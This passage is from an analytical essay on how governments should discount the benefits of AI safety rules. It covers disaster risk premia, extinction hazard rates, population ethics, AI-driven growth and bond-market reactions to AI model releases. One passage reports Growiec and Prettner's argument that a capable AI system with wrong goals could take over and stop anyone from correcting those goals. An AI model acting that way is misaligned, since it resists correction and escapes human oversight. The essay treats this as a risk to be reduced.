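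A disaster must also be large enough to affect national consumption. The IFoA, Britain's professional body for actuaries, responded to the review with *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026), which gives flood defences as an example of social insurance. But a flood in one town can ruin its residents while barely changing the national total, so a flood barrier might not qualify for the lower rate. The $50 million AI rule would not qualify either if the accident it might prevent would kill 1,000 people but leave the economy almost unchanged. Its beta would be close to zero, so the risk-free rate would be appropriate.

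### Economic models of rare disasters

The simplest model gives a tiny price of risk because ordinary booms and slumps are mild. In 2006, Robert Barro revived the idea that investors also fear rare economic collapses, which may not appear in recent data. In Freeman and Groom's version of his model, consumption has a 1.7% chance each year of falling by 29%. That possibility makes safe assets more attractive and risky ones less so, which may explain why shares have earned much more than bonds.

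Even a small chance of disaster can change a project's discount rate substantially. In one of Freeman and Groom's examples, there is a 2% chance that consumption will be about 40% lower in ten years. Two projects each have an expected benefit of £100 million if the collapse doesn't happen. If it does, one pays £500 million and the other loses £200 million. With an η of 1, the discount rate is 1.65% for the first and 3.01% for the second. Without the possibility of collapse, the rate would be about 2.5% for both.

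Robert Pindyck and Neng Wang extended this approach in 2013 by letting disasters vary in size. Their model uses a power distribution, whose main parameter determines how quickly the probability of a loss falls as its size grows. Researchers can estimate this parameter from past disasters.

### How Freeman and Groom arrived at −0.5%

Freeman and Groom applied both models to Britain. They counted a disaster whenever consumption per person fell by more than 5% in a year. Between 1831 and 2025, this happened in 1916, 1917, 1921, 1940 and 2020. They then imagined projects that pay one unit in a normal year and up to 80% more or less in a disaster. The table shows their results with an η of 1.25. The last three columns are in percentage points.

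| Model | Yearly chance of disaster | Average loss | Change in risk-free rate | Premium if the project pays 80% less in a disaster | Premium if it pays 80% more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barro | 1.7% | 29% | −1.63 | +0.72 | −0.70 |
| Pindyck–Wang, 1831–2025 | 2.6% | 10.4% | −0.74 | +0.31 | −0.30 |
| Pindyck–Wang, last 100 years | 2.0% | 13.4% | −0.77 | +0.33 | −0.31 |
| Pindyck–Wang, last 50 years | 2.0% | 13.1% | −0.75 | +0.32 | −0.31 |

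They used these results to make two adjustments that happen to be the same size. The first lowers the Ramsey estimate of the risk-free rate by half a percentage point, which affects every project. The second is a risk premium of −0.5% for social insurance.

The figures behind the first adjustment look too large. In Barro's disaster, a guaranteed dollar is worth 1.53 times as much as usual. A 1.7% chance of such a disaster raises the dollar's average value by 0.9%, so the risk-free rate should fall by 0.9 percentage points. Freeman and Groom subtract another 0.73 points for the expected loss of consumption, but the 0.9 points already include that loss. Correcting the Pindyck–Wang rows in the same way gives a fall of about 0.4 points.

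Even that is right only if the 1.5% growth forecast describes years without disasters. Freeman and Groom chose 1.5% partly to match average growth over the past 50 years, which includes the collapse of 2020. If the forecast already allows for disasters, the discount rate falls by about 0.2 percentage points in Barro's model and by 0.05 or less in the others. The Ramsey estimate would then be 2.2% to 2.3% instead of 1.875%. That range is still close to the 2% Freeman and Groom recommend.

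This problem does not affect the social insurance premium, because the last two columns come from a separate calculation. Freeman and Groom's −0.5% lies between the Barro and Pindyck–Wang results, but they give no formula for choosing it. For standard projects, they doubled the premium their models supported, from 0.5% to 1%. They did not do the same for social insurance, which would have given −1%.

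A more basic problem is that the imagined project delivers most of its benefits in normal years. A rule that delivers benefits only in disasters is much closer to the one-dollar example, for which no fixed premium works well.

Five disasters also provide very little evidence about extreme losses. The estimates from 1831 to 2025 imply that consumption falls by at least 40% in about one year in 80,000, while those from the last 100 years imply about one in 7,000. The two sets of data give almost the same premium but very different chances of a disaster this large, which is the kind that matters most here, and neither provides evidence about dangers from new technology.

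### Why large policies cannot be judged one at a time

The beta formula assumes that a project is too small to change the economy. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show what can go wrong when a project is large enough to do so. In their example, two catastrophes will each halve future consumption unless society prevents them. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and in the future. They set η at 2 and ignore discounting.

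If only one of the two catastrophes existed, society would give up at most 33% of its consumption to prevent it. Because the other also threatens to make people poorer, the limit rises to 40%. Preventing either one at a cost of 35% therefore passes a cost-benefit test on its own. But society should prevent only one, because once it has paid 35% to prevent the first, preventing the second is worth only 33% of its remaining consumption, less than the 35% it would cost. Martin and Pindyck calculate that preventing both would still be better than preventing neither.

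Choosing the best single policy first and then considering the others can also miss the best plan. In another of their examples, with three catastrophes, preventing the first is by far the best choice if society can prevent only one, but the best plan overall is to prevent the second and third and accept the first.

A $50 million AI rule costs too little to cause this problem by itself, although many small policies could cause it together. The size of the benefit matters even for a cheap rule. The factor of 1.9 is right for a small benefit that arrives during a disaster, such as food from a stockpile. A rule that prevented the disaster would restore all the lost consumption, and each dollar restored would make the next one less valuable. With an η of 1.25, those dollars would be worth about 1.4 times as much on average as dollars in normal times. The factor of 1.4 applies even if the rule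 only makes the disaster slightly less likely, because the rule offers a small chance of avoiding the entire loss.

### Would an AI safety rule have a negative beta?

A rule that pays off in disasters seems at first to warrant a lower discount rate. If someone used an AI model to shut down power grids or spread a dangerous virus, the economy would shrink, and a rule that reduced the risk would bring its largest benefits in the worst outcomes. The same reasoning once led several economists to expect a negative beta for cutting carbon emissions. If the main uncertainty is how much damage warming does, greater damage makes people poorer and emissions cuts more valuable.

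Dietz and colleagues found the opposite, with beta positive and close to 1 for benefits up to about a century away. They ran a version of DICE, Nordhaus's climate model, 50,000 times while varying ten uncertain factors, including productivity growth, the climate's response to emissions and the damage from warming. Faster growth makes people richer and also raises emissions, which makes cutting them more valuable. This outweighed the effect of uncertainty about damage.

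The implications for AI here are inferred, not estimated. AI could make people much richer, and the most capable systems might also be the most dangerous. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be slow or fast, and only fast progress carries a risk of disaster, with a 4% chance of one that cuts consumption by 40%. If fast progress doubles consumption before the disaster, the survivors are 20% richer than people in the slow case. An extra dollar for the survivors is worth 11% more than a certain dollar, so the rule works as insurance. If fast progress triples consumption, that extra dollar is worth 24% less than a certain one, and the rule's discount rate should include a positive risk premium.

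The sign of beta therefore depends on whether the harm AI could do is more uncertain than how rich it could make people. Incomes are unlikely to triple in five years, so a negative beta is more plausible for a rule against near-term misuse than for one against dangers 30 years away. Both cases assume that some people survive the disaster and would value an extra dollar.

Dietz and colleagues point out that a higher beta raises a rule's expected benefit as well as its discount rate, so a positive beta would not necessarily make the rule less valuable. With American growth of 2%, volatility of 4% and an η of 2, the larger benefit outweighs the higher discount rate for any beta above −10.5. Similarly, in the AI example, if people are three times richer, a 40% loss is three times larger in dollars. With an η of 1.25, preventing it adds about three-quarters as much to wellbeing as preventing a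 40% loss at today's incomes. An official who raised the discount rate because the danger comes with wealth, but still valued the loss at today's incomes, would undervalue the rule.

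## What if the catastrophe would end the society that is doing the discounting?

A disaster that leaves survivors poor can justify a lower discount rate, but one that leaves no survivors can justify a higher one, because a dollar that arrives afterwards helps nobody. Economists can account for this possibility by adding one term to the Ramsey rule, but the new formula gives wrong answers about regulations meant to prevent extinction.

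### The hazard rate

Let h be the hazard rate, the yearly probability that a catastrophe ends society. If h is constant, the chance that society still exists in year t is about e^(−ht). An appraiser who wants to maximise expected welfare multiplies each year's welfare by that chance, which has the same effect as raising pure time preference by h. The Ramsey rule becomes

r = δ + h + ηg

δ and h enter the formula in the same way, but δ is an ethical weight and h is a forecast. Stern's 0.1% was entirely a forecast, so in this notation his δ is zero and his h is 0.1%.

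A small yearly hazard adds up over a century. The table converts five estimates into yearly rates. Freeman and Groom discuss three of them, by Stern, the astronomer Martin Rees and the economist David Newbery. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), by Growiec and Prettner, includes the other two. These are the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus in March 2026, a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, and the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six for the next century.

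| Estimate | Yearly hazard | Chance that society ends within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 0.07% | 7% |
| Stern | 0.1% | 10% |
| Ord | 0.18% | 17% |
| Rees | 0.7% | 50% |
| Newbery | 1% | 63% |

None of these figures is reliable. One respondent to Freeman and Groom's survey thought Stern's number was "sort of pulled out of thin air". Rees was giving the odds that civilisation would get through the century "without a serious setback", which is much less severe than extinction, and Ord included permanent collapses that leave survivors. Metaculus forecasters face no penalty for underestimating the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to score them if it happened.

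Britain's old 3.5% discount rate included one percentage point for extinction and several other risks. Freeman and Groom traced that percentage point to four papers. Newbery's paper estimated the risk of human extinction, but the other three used individuals' risk of death, such as the 1975 death rate of 1.18%.

An individual's chance of dying has little to do with whether society survives. Freeman and Groom imagine two societies with the same population and the same wellbeing in every year. Everyone dies at 65 in the first and at 70 in the second, and a newborn immediately replaces each person who dies. A discount rate based on mortality would give the future less weight in the first society, although a benefit in year 100 would do just as much good in either one.

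The British term raises the discount rate, so it lowers the value placed on preventing a distant catastrophe. Adding a percentage point to the rate cuts the present value of a benefit in year 100 by more than 60%, even if the benefit is protection from a catastrophe. The term is easy to mistake for a precaution, and Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023), in *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, praised it as the kind of risk aversion that regulators need.

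Freeman and Groom recommend leaving extinction out of the standard discount rate. For ordinary projects, leaving it out overstates a benefit in year 100 by only about 10% if Stern's estimate of the extinction hazard is about right.

### A rule that changes its own discount rate

Adding h to the discount rate works only if the hazard is constant and no policy affects it. A rule meant to prevent extinction breaks the second condition because it changes the hazard, and therefore the discount rate officials use to judge the rule.

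If society has the same welfare every year until it ends, its whole future is worth 1/(δ + h) years of that welfare, where δ is the rate of pure time preference and h is the annual probability that society ends. If δ is 0.5%, the future is worth about 67 years of welfare when h is 1% and about 167 years when h is 0.1%.

A rule that reduces the chance of extinction once, by 0.1 percentage points, is worth 0.1% of the future it might save, which is 0.07 years at the higher hazard and 0.17 years at the lower one. A permanent cut in h from 1% to 0.9% is worth far more because it lowers the risk in every year society survives. It raises the value of the future from 66.7 to 71.4 years, a gain of about 4.8 years.

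An official who discounted this permanent cut at the old rate would get its value slightly wrong. She would value each year's reduction in risk at 0.1% of 67 years, then discount those yearly gains at 1.5%, for a total of 4.4 years. The error grows with the share of the danger that the rule removes. The table shows the case where society faces only one threat to its survival and the rule eliminates it forever.

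| Yearly risk that the rule eliminates | True gain, in years of welfare | Gain when discounted at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 33 | 28 |
| 0.5% | 100 | 50 |
| 1% | 133 | 44 |
| 5% | 182 | 17 |

Once the risk is above 0.5% a year, the official would pay less to remove a greater danger. At 5% she would pay less than at 0.1%, because she doubts that anyone will be around to benefit, even though people would be around if she adopted the rule.

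Counting the danger twice is another mistake that matters even for a modest rule. The official makes it if she estimates how much the cut from 1% to 0.9% improves the chance of survival in each future year, then discounts those improvements at a rate that includes h. She gets 1.7 years instead of 4.8.

Growiec and Prettner avoid both mistakes in their model of an AI takeover. They multiply each year's wellbeing by a discount factor and, separately, by the probability that humanity has survived until then. The risk of extinction can vary from year to year, and a policy can lower it without changing the discount rate.

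### Why later dangers matter

The risk from other dangers does belong in the calculation, because saving society from one catastrophe is worth less if another is likely to destroy it soon afterwards. The philosopher David Thorstad has used this point to challenge people who think both that extinction is very likely and that reducing the risk has astronomical value.

They can answer that the danger is temporary. If h is 1% for the next 50 years and 0.1% after that, the future is worth 114 years of welfare, compared with 67 if h stays at 1%. So someone who thinks the danger is temporary has more reason to pay for safety now than someone who expects it to last.

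Pure time preference also matters more if later risks are low. Lowering δ from 0.5% to zero raises the value of the future from 67 to 100 years when h is 1%, but from 167 to 1,000 years when h is 0.1%.

Winter and colleagues suggest a discount rate of zero for irreversible harms, arguing that nobody can invest a resource that is gone forever. If this meant setting both h and δ to zero, a future of constant welfare would have infinite value, and any reduction in extinction risk would justify any cost. Setting only δ to zero avoids this as long as some risk remains.

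### When a change is too large for a discount rate

The present-value formula also assumes that a project is marginal, meaning too small to change how fast the economy grows. Dietz and Hepburn (2013), in *Benefit–cost analysis of non-marginal climate and energy projects*, show that using the formula for larger projects can produce serious errors. Their examples include global carbon emissions targets and a hydropower dam in a small economy.

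Freeman and Groom give an example in which consumption per person is £25,000 today and will certainly be £30,535 in ten years. With a δ of 0.5%, an η of 2 and growth of 2%, the discount rate is 4.5%. At that rate, a project that gives everyone an extra £10,000 in year 10 is worth £6,376 per person today. But the last pound of the £10,000 does less good than the first, and the more people give up today, the harder each further pound is to spare. Comparing wellbeing directly shows that each person should pay at most £4,029, equivalent to a discount rate of 9.1%.

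For large losses, the formula instead gives too low a value. If the project prevented people from losing 90% of their consumption in year 10, the formula would value it at about £17,500 per person. The direct comparison gives a higher figure, about £21,900, because the last pounds someone has are the most valuable.

Freeman and Groom think few government projects are large enough for this to matter. With an η of 2, the formula overstates a benefit by more than 10% only if the benefit exceeds 5.6% of consumption, or about £77 billion a year for 45 million adults. Extinction would remove all consumption, so an appraiser has to value the total loss even if a rule reduces the probability of extinction by only one in a million.

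For changes this large, they recommend explicit welfare analysis. For extinction, the appraiser would forecast consumption, population and the chance of survival with and without the rule. She would convert each possible future into wellbeing, year by year, and weight it by that future's probability and by δ. The rule's money value is the most that people today could give up while keeping total welfare at least as high as it would be without the rule. She would not need the discount rate r, because her forecasts would already include growth and survival.

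Suppose 45 million adults each consume £25,000 a year, and a year of life is worth three times that much to them. If h is 1% and consumption stays constant, the future is worth 200 years of national consumption, or £225 trillion. A one-off, one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk is then worth £225 million. If h is 0.1%, the same cut is worth about £560 million.

Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, argues that discount rates are unhelpful and misleading even for climate policy, partly because they use time as a proxy for economic growth. When extinction is possible, a discount rate that includes h also uses time as a proxy for survival, although the risk may be concentrated in a few decades.

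Explicit welfare analysis still needs probabilities, but Freeman and Groom include catastrophic AI among the dangers that may have no meaningful probability. They mention minimax regret as an alternative, which means choosing the option the government would regret least in the worst case. For extinction, this would almost always favour prevention, even if the danger were almost certainly imaginary, because losing the future is worse than wasting money. They advise the Treasury to accept such arguments only in very limited cases, since people often claim that a probability is unknowable when it is only hard to estimate.

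### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Expected values can lead to the same extreme conclusion if the worst outcomes are bad enough. In a 2009 paper on climate change, Weitzman set out what he called the dismal theorem, which shows how an expected loss can become infinite.

If η is 2, wellbeing has no lower limit as consumption approaches zero, and each halving of someone's consumption reduces her wellbeing by more than the previous halving did. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that consumption falls to a tenth of its normal level, a 1-in-10,000 chance that it falls to a hundredth, a 1-in-100,000 chance that it falls to a thousandth, and so on. Each disaster is a tenth as likely as the one before but reduces wellbeing by about ten times as much, so each adds about the same amount to the expected loss. Because the list never ends, the total has no limit.

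More generally, suppose that the chance of consumption falling below a fraction x of its normal level is proportional to x^k when x is small. A low k means a "fat tail", in which extreme losses are relatively likely. If η is above 1, the expected loss of wellbeing is infinite when

k ≤ η − 1

In the example, k is 1 and η is 2, so the condition just holds. With Freeman and Groom's η of 1.25, it holds only if k is 0.25 or less. A fall to a hundredth of normal consumption would then have to be more than half as likely as a fall to a tenth, which is a much stronger assumption. Weitzman's own result was about the value of one extra guaranteed dollar in the future, which becomes infinite under a weaker condition, k ≤ η.

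He thought fat tails were hard to rule out because we have so little data. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, we have to estimate its width, and extreme outcomes become far more likely once we allow for the chance that the curve is much wider than it looks. A higher discount rate does not help, since any fraction of an infinite loss is still infinite.

Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under narrow conditions and has implausible implications. If wellbeing had no lower limit, society would give up nearly everything to avoid the tiniest chance of zero consumption, but people accept small risks of death every day. He also argued that a climate catastrophe would require several things to go wrong together, including a failure to act while evidence of the danger built up.

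The argument about learning is less reassuring if a catastrophe could happen without a useful warning. Growiec and Prettner argue that developers would have to get an AI system's goals right before it became able to take over, because after that it would stop anyone from correcting those goals. Other experts doubt that such a takeover is at all likely, but they are questioning its probability, not the chance of recovering from it.

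Weitzman himself made the loss finite by using something like a value of a statistical life for civilisation. If extinction is the worst possible outcome and the future is worth 67 years of welfare, a 1-in-1,000 risk of disaster has an expected loss of at most 0.067 years. But the answer depends on the limit chosen. In the example with η at 2, the list contains three disasters if it stops when consumption reaches a thousandth of normal, and six if it stops at a millionth, which doubles the expected loss. An appraiser cannot work out where to stop from data on recessions.

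### Do people who will never exist count?

An appraiser who counts extinction as a loss of 67 years of welfare has to assume that it matters if future people never exist, and decide how good a life must be for its existence to make the world better. The Ramsey rule cannot settle either question. It compares an extra dollar in one year with an extra dollar in another, so adding the same constant to everyone's utility leaves the discount rate unchanged. But extinction eliminates people's utility entirely, including the constant, so the size of the loss depends heavily on that constant.

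Suppose η is 1 and let c* be the level of consumption at which adding another life makes the world neither better nor worse. The welfare of someone who consumes c is then ln(c/c*), where ln is the natural logarithm. The table uses the earlier example of 45 million adults who each consume £25,000, with δ = 0.5% and h = 1%.

| Neutral level of consumption, c* | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Value of a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk |
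|---|---|---|
| £1,250 | 3.0 | £225 million |
| £5,000 | 1.6 | £121 million |
| £20,000 | 0.2 | £17 million |
| £30,000 | −0.2 | −£14 million |

The discount rate is 1.5% in every row. The negative value in the last row means that adding more lives with consumption of £25,000 would not improve the world. It does not mean that people living at that level would be better off dead, so an appraiser who accepted the value would have to count the harm of killing living people separately.

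Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the first war. But he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild, and civilisation might continue for a very long time.

Parfit's conclusion fits the total view, which holds that more wellbeing makes the world better, whether it comes from existing people being happier or from there being more happy people. The total view explains why extinction seems so much worse than a disaster that leaves survivors. It also implies that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Parfit called this the "repugnant conclusion" and spent years looking for a theory that avoided it.

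A critical-level view avoids the original version by counting the wellbeing in a life relative to some threshold, which amounts to choosing a higher c*. But then a life that is worth living but below the threshold makes the world worse. Adding many such lives could be worse than adding a few miserable ones, which most people find just as hard to accept.

Other philosophers hold person-affecting views, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Jan Narveson wrote that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. On this view, nobody misses out by never being born, so extinction is bad mainly because it kills people who are already alive. This matches how many people think about having children. But most people also think it would be wrong to create someone whose life would be nothing but suffering, and it is hard to explain why suffering would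 count against creating someone if happiness would not count in favour. Long-term policies also change who is born, so a strict version of the view would find little wrong with leaving later generations a ruined planet, as long as their lives were still worth living.

Some philosophers who give priority to preventing suffering might see little or even negative value in a long future if they expected it to contain much misery. Others think humanity's survival matters for reasons other than the total amount of wellbeing. Samuel Scheffler, for example, has argued that much of what we do now, such as searching for a cure for cancer, would seem pointless if we knew nobody would come after us.

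British appraisers have not had to choose among these views because they measure welfare per person, so population size does not matter. Freeman and Groom set population ethics aside when they choose δ. But average welfare is undefined if a catastrophe leaves nobody alive.

Winter and colleagues would make future generations a separate group in the part of an American appraisal that shows who gains and loses. Ministers or regulators could then see how much of a rule's estimated benefit depended on people not yet born. But they would still have to decide whether that group includes people who will be born only if the rule succeeds.

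## What happens to both approaches if AI greatly speeds up growth?

Official discount rates assume that economies will keep growing at roughly 1% to 2% a year. Some economists think advanced AI could raise that to 10% or more, because machines would do both research and ordinary work. Growiec and Prettner think growth could eventually approach 20–30% a year, the rate at which computing power has increased in the past.

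### A discount rate of 13%

With growth of 10%, a δ of 0.5% and an η of 1.25, the Ramsey rule gives

r = 0.5% + 1.25 × 10% = 13%

If growth is 10% a year, a dollar in year 20 is worth about 9 cents today, compared with 63 cents if growth is 1.5%. This is sensible for small sums of money. After 20 years people consume 6.7 times as much as now, and an extra dollar does them about an eleventh as much good, so there is little point in giving up a dollar today to spare them a $5 repair bill.

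The full 13% applies only if fast growth is certain. Suppose there is a 10% chance that growth will be 10% and a 90% chance that it will be 1.5%. An appraiser who averages the discount factors gets a rate of 2.8% for year 20, not much above the 2.4% she would use if slow growth were certain. But if the accident she wants to prevent could happen only if growth is fast, she should discount its monetary losses at 13%, because the people bearing them would be rich.

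The same rate is misleading for survival, because people do not value their lives less when they become richer.

### Why lives keep their value

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, gives a formula for the value of a year of life. Growth raises that value by ηg a year, as in ordinary times, and by a further g/v because the year itself becomes more enjoyable. Here v is the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption. Subtracting both from the Ramsey rate leaves

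effective rate for lives = δ − g/v

Jones, an economist at Stanford, puts v at about 6 for the United States, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000. With 10% growth, the effective rate therefore starts at −1.2%, so a year of life saved later counts for slightly more than one saved now. If η is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling, however much people consume. As people approach it, v rises without limit, g/v shrinks towards zero, and the effective rate settles at δ however fast the economy grows.

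The table applies this to the hypothetical $50 million rule, which avoids ten deaths on average. The figures are for an accident in year 20 and a VSL that rises in proportion to the value of a year of life.

| Assumption about the VSL | Benefit today with 1.5% growth | Benefit today with 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at $14.2 million | $89 million | $12 million |
| Rises in line with income | $120 million | $83 million |
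| Follows Jones's formula | $135 million | $167 million |

With 10% growth, the rule fails only if the appraiser mistakenly holds the VSL constant. The last row is less certain than it looks, because nobody has observed how much people nearly seven times richer than Americans would pay for safety.

### How much extinction risk is faster growth worth?

Jones also asks when society should accept a risk of extinction in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year but adds a yearly probability h of extinction. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as

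h × v ≤ g

The left side is the expected loss of life and the right side is the gain in consumption, both measured as a share of yearly consumption. Pure time preference does not appear because Jones assumes the gain and the loss both last forever, so discounting shrinks them equally.

If h is 1%, society should keep using AI until v rises from 6 to 10. This takes 40 years if η is 1, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached one in three. If η is 2, it takes four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. Freeman and Groom's η of 1.25 gives about 13 years and a risk of 13%. If h is 2%, society should not use AI at all for any of these values of η, because the loss already exceeds the gain on the first day.

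Jones calls his two values of h "completely made up", but comparing them shows what a safety rule could be worth. If η is 1.25, a rule that cut h from 2% to 1% would make AI worth using for 13 years, and society's expected wellbeing would be about 4% higher than without AI. In this model, part of the benefit of safety is that it allows growth that would otherwise be too dangerous to accept.

His second model assumes a one-time risk of extinction when society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the largest risk worth taking. The row for 1.25 uses Freeman and Groom's η in his formula.

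| η | AI raises growth to 10% | AI makes consumption infinite at once | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 1.25 | 17% | 32% | 40% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

A higher η raises the discount rate for money and also makes society more cautious about extinction. With growth of 10% and an η of 2, the Ramsey rate is 20.5%, and a dollar in year 20 is worth about 2 cents today. The same η reduces the acceptable risk from 17% to 4.9%, because people who gain little from extra wealth have little reason to risk their lives for it. In Jones's model, a high η therefore strengthens the case for spending on safety, though an official who saw only the 20.5% rate could easily conclude the opposite.

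Longer lives raise the acceptable extinction risk because they offset deaths directly, without the diminishing returns that apply to wealth. They also reverse the effect of discounting. When Jones gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% at an η of 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change in weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. The 91% figure depends on counting the extra people alive in later centuries as a gain. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, a view Parfit would have rejected.

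The choice between AI and no AI is also too stark. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an online extension of the first model, allows 2% growth to continue after society stops using AI. With η close to 1, the best period of AI use falls from 37 years to 15. Houlden then considers a six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. Time preference matters again here because a pause delays the gains from growth. In his examples, the pause is worthwhile only if η is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause cuts risk by the larger amount.

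Growiec and Prettner find that a planner with realistic risk aversion would pay a great deal to reduce the danger, and might reject the technology if some risk remained. The second result fails only if utility has no upper limit, and even then the planner would pay heavily for safety. The case for caution therefore depends on how much extreme wealth would benefit people, which present-day evidence on η can only suggest.

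### Why hope and fear could both raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in an online post that real interest rates would rise whether people expected AI to make them much richer or to kill them in a catastrophe, because either expectation gives people less reason to save and so fewer want to lend. The Ramsey rule with a hazard rate has the same implication. An official who prefers market returns therefore could not tell from a rise in rates alone which outcome investors expected.

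*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) develops the theory behind the conclusion that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly wrong. That conclusion was based on real interest rates over 30 to 50 years, which were low at the time.

Low interest rates are good evidence that investors do not confidently expect either very fast growth or extinction, but much weaker evidence about whether they give either outcome a moderate probability. Suppose the 30-year rate would be 2.4% without AI. A 10% chance that growth immediately jumps to 10% would raise it to only 2.7%, and so would a 10% chance of extinction within those 30 years. The effects are almost the same because extinction would make a bond worthless and very fast growth would make it nearly worthless. Even if the bond market were perfectly informed, an official could not tell from rates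 which outcome investors expected.

This makes market rates perverse for appraising protection against extinction, because the official would discount the future most heavily when investors thought the danger was greatest. Suppose investors came to believe in a 2% yearly risk of extinction, and the real yield rose from 2% to 4%. The present value of a $142 million benefit in year 30 would fall from $78 million to $44 million, so a safety rule costing $50 million would no longer pass a cost-benefit test.

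The link between growth and interest rates is also disputed. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that it depends on the kind of growth. If AI mainly produced more of what people already buy, an extra dollar would soon matter less to them. If it produced new things worth having, such as treatments for ageing, even rich people might want to save for them. Competition for wealth could also raise rates. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models an economy in which the income that workers lose to AI goes to whoever is wealthy when it arrives. One-year interest rates reach 10–16% before then, compared with about 3% without that competition.

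### What bond yields did when new models came out

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, examined whether American bond yields reacted to 15 releases of major AI models from five developers in 2023 and 2024. They followed yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average. Under Chow and colleagues' argument, yields would have risen if the releases had made investors expect faster growth or greater danger.

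The expanded version, Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, updated July 2026), covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. Average yields again fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-linked bonds also fell, so lower expected inflation cannot fully explain the drop.

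To see whether chance could explain the falls in yields, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After allowing for the number of bonds tested, they found that chance would produce such an extreme result about 4% of the time over 15 days either side of a release, and about 13% over 30 days. They then sorted the releases by whether the median Metaculus forecast of when general AI would arrive moved earlier or later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier, but did not change significantly around the 13 where it moved later.

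Thirty dates is a small sample, and other news was moving markets at the same time. GPT-4, for example, came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. The direction of the result stays the same when any three dates are removed, but removing some combinations of two or three makes it statistically insignificant. Andrews and Farboodi also report a 2026 follow-up by Björkegren, who found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A general theory of how investors react to AI progress would have to explain that difference.

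### Why yields might have fallen

In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, assuming an η of 2. Alternatively, it lowered the yearly probability of extinction or the end of scarcity by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to nearly three percentage points, so investors would have had to start with a yearly probability of about 3%, unless other news kept raising it. That seems too high for people who were lending to the government for 30 years at low real rates.

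Perhaps investors never believed in either extreme, and each release made them more confident that AI was an ordinary technology. This would explain low yields, but it fits poorly with the finding that yields fell most when forecasters thought progress had sped up.

Precaution could also limit how much the risk-free rate rises. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate how much growth would justify the capital spending of five large technology companies, which was $155 billion in 2022 and is forecast to be about $755 billion in 2026. Their model implies long-run growth of about 7% a year on average, with enormous uncertainty. If that growth were certain, the Ramsey rate would be over 9% at an η of 1.25. But in their model the risk-free rate rises by only about half a percentage point, because uncertainty about the future makes safe assets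 more attractive.

Andrews and Farboodi doubt that precaution explains the falls in yields around releases. In their model, uncertainty about long-run growth builds up over time, so greater uncertainty should lower yields more at longer maturities. They found little sign of this over maturities of four to ten years, although they had too few releases to detect a small difference. Fear of a disaster that leaves some people alive could also lower yields, as in Barro's model. Chen (2026) studies a related motive, buying technology shares as partial insurance against losing one's job to AI.

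Two other explanations concern who gains from AI. In later work by Maresca, good news about AI makes shareholders richer but lowers the expected consumption of the households whose saving determines bond prices. Andrews and Farboodi also cite Caballero's *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026) for the idea that the gains go to wealthy people who save much of their income and want safe assets. Kung and colleagues suggest that AI could improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. In each case, yields could fall even while investors expected faster growth.

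The evidence suggests that investors react to AI releases, but it cannot show whether they expect more growth, less growth or less danger. The lower yields should therefore not be taken as evidence that AI had become safer.

### Which parts of each approach survive

The Ramsey rule still works for small sums if the appraiser applies it separately to each possible growth path, using that path's own discount factors, VSL and risk of catastrophe, and then averages the present values. Faster growth then makes little difference to the present value of avoided deaths. For extinction, she needs the explicit welfare analysis that Freeman and Groom recommend. η matters in that analysis because it determines how much society gains from becoming rich.

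Market rates remain useful for spreading a rule's compliance costs over the next few years, and for checking whether a growth forecast is far from what investors expect. They become harder to use for distant benefits, because AI could widen the gap between safe and risky returns. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the return that investors require on shares rises by about 3 percentage points more than the risk-free rate does. If the return on all private capital rose by as much, an official who started from a 2% bond yield would move to 2.5%, and one who started from America's 7% would move to about 10.5%. The first would value the same $142 million benefit in year 30 at $68 million, and the second would value it at $7 million.

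## How strong is the case if only people alive today are counted?

A government could avoid many disputes about the distant future by asking only whether a safety programme's benefits to people alive now justify its cost. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the American government should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even on that basis. They think arguments from future generations are a poor guide for democracies, because such arguments could justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction.

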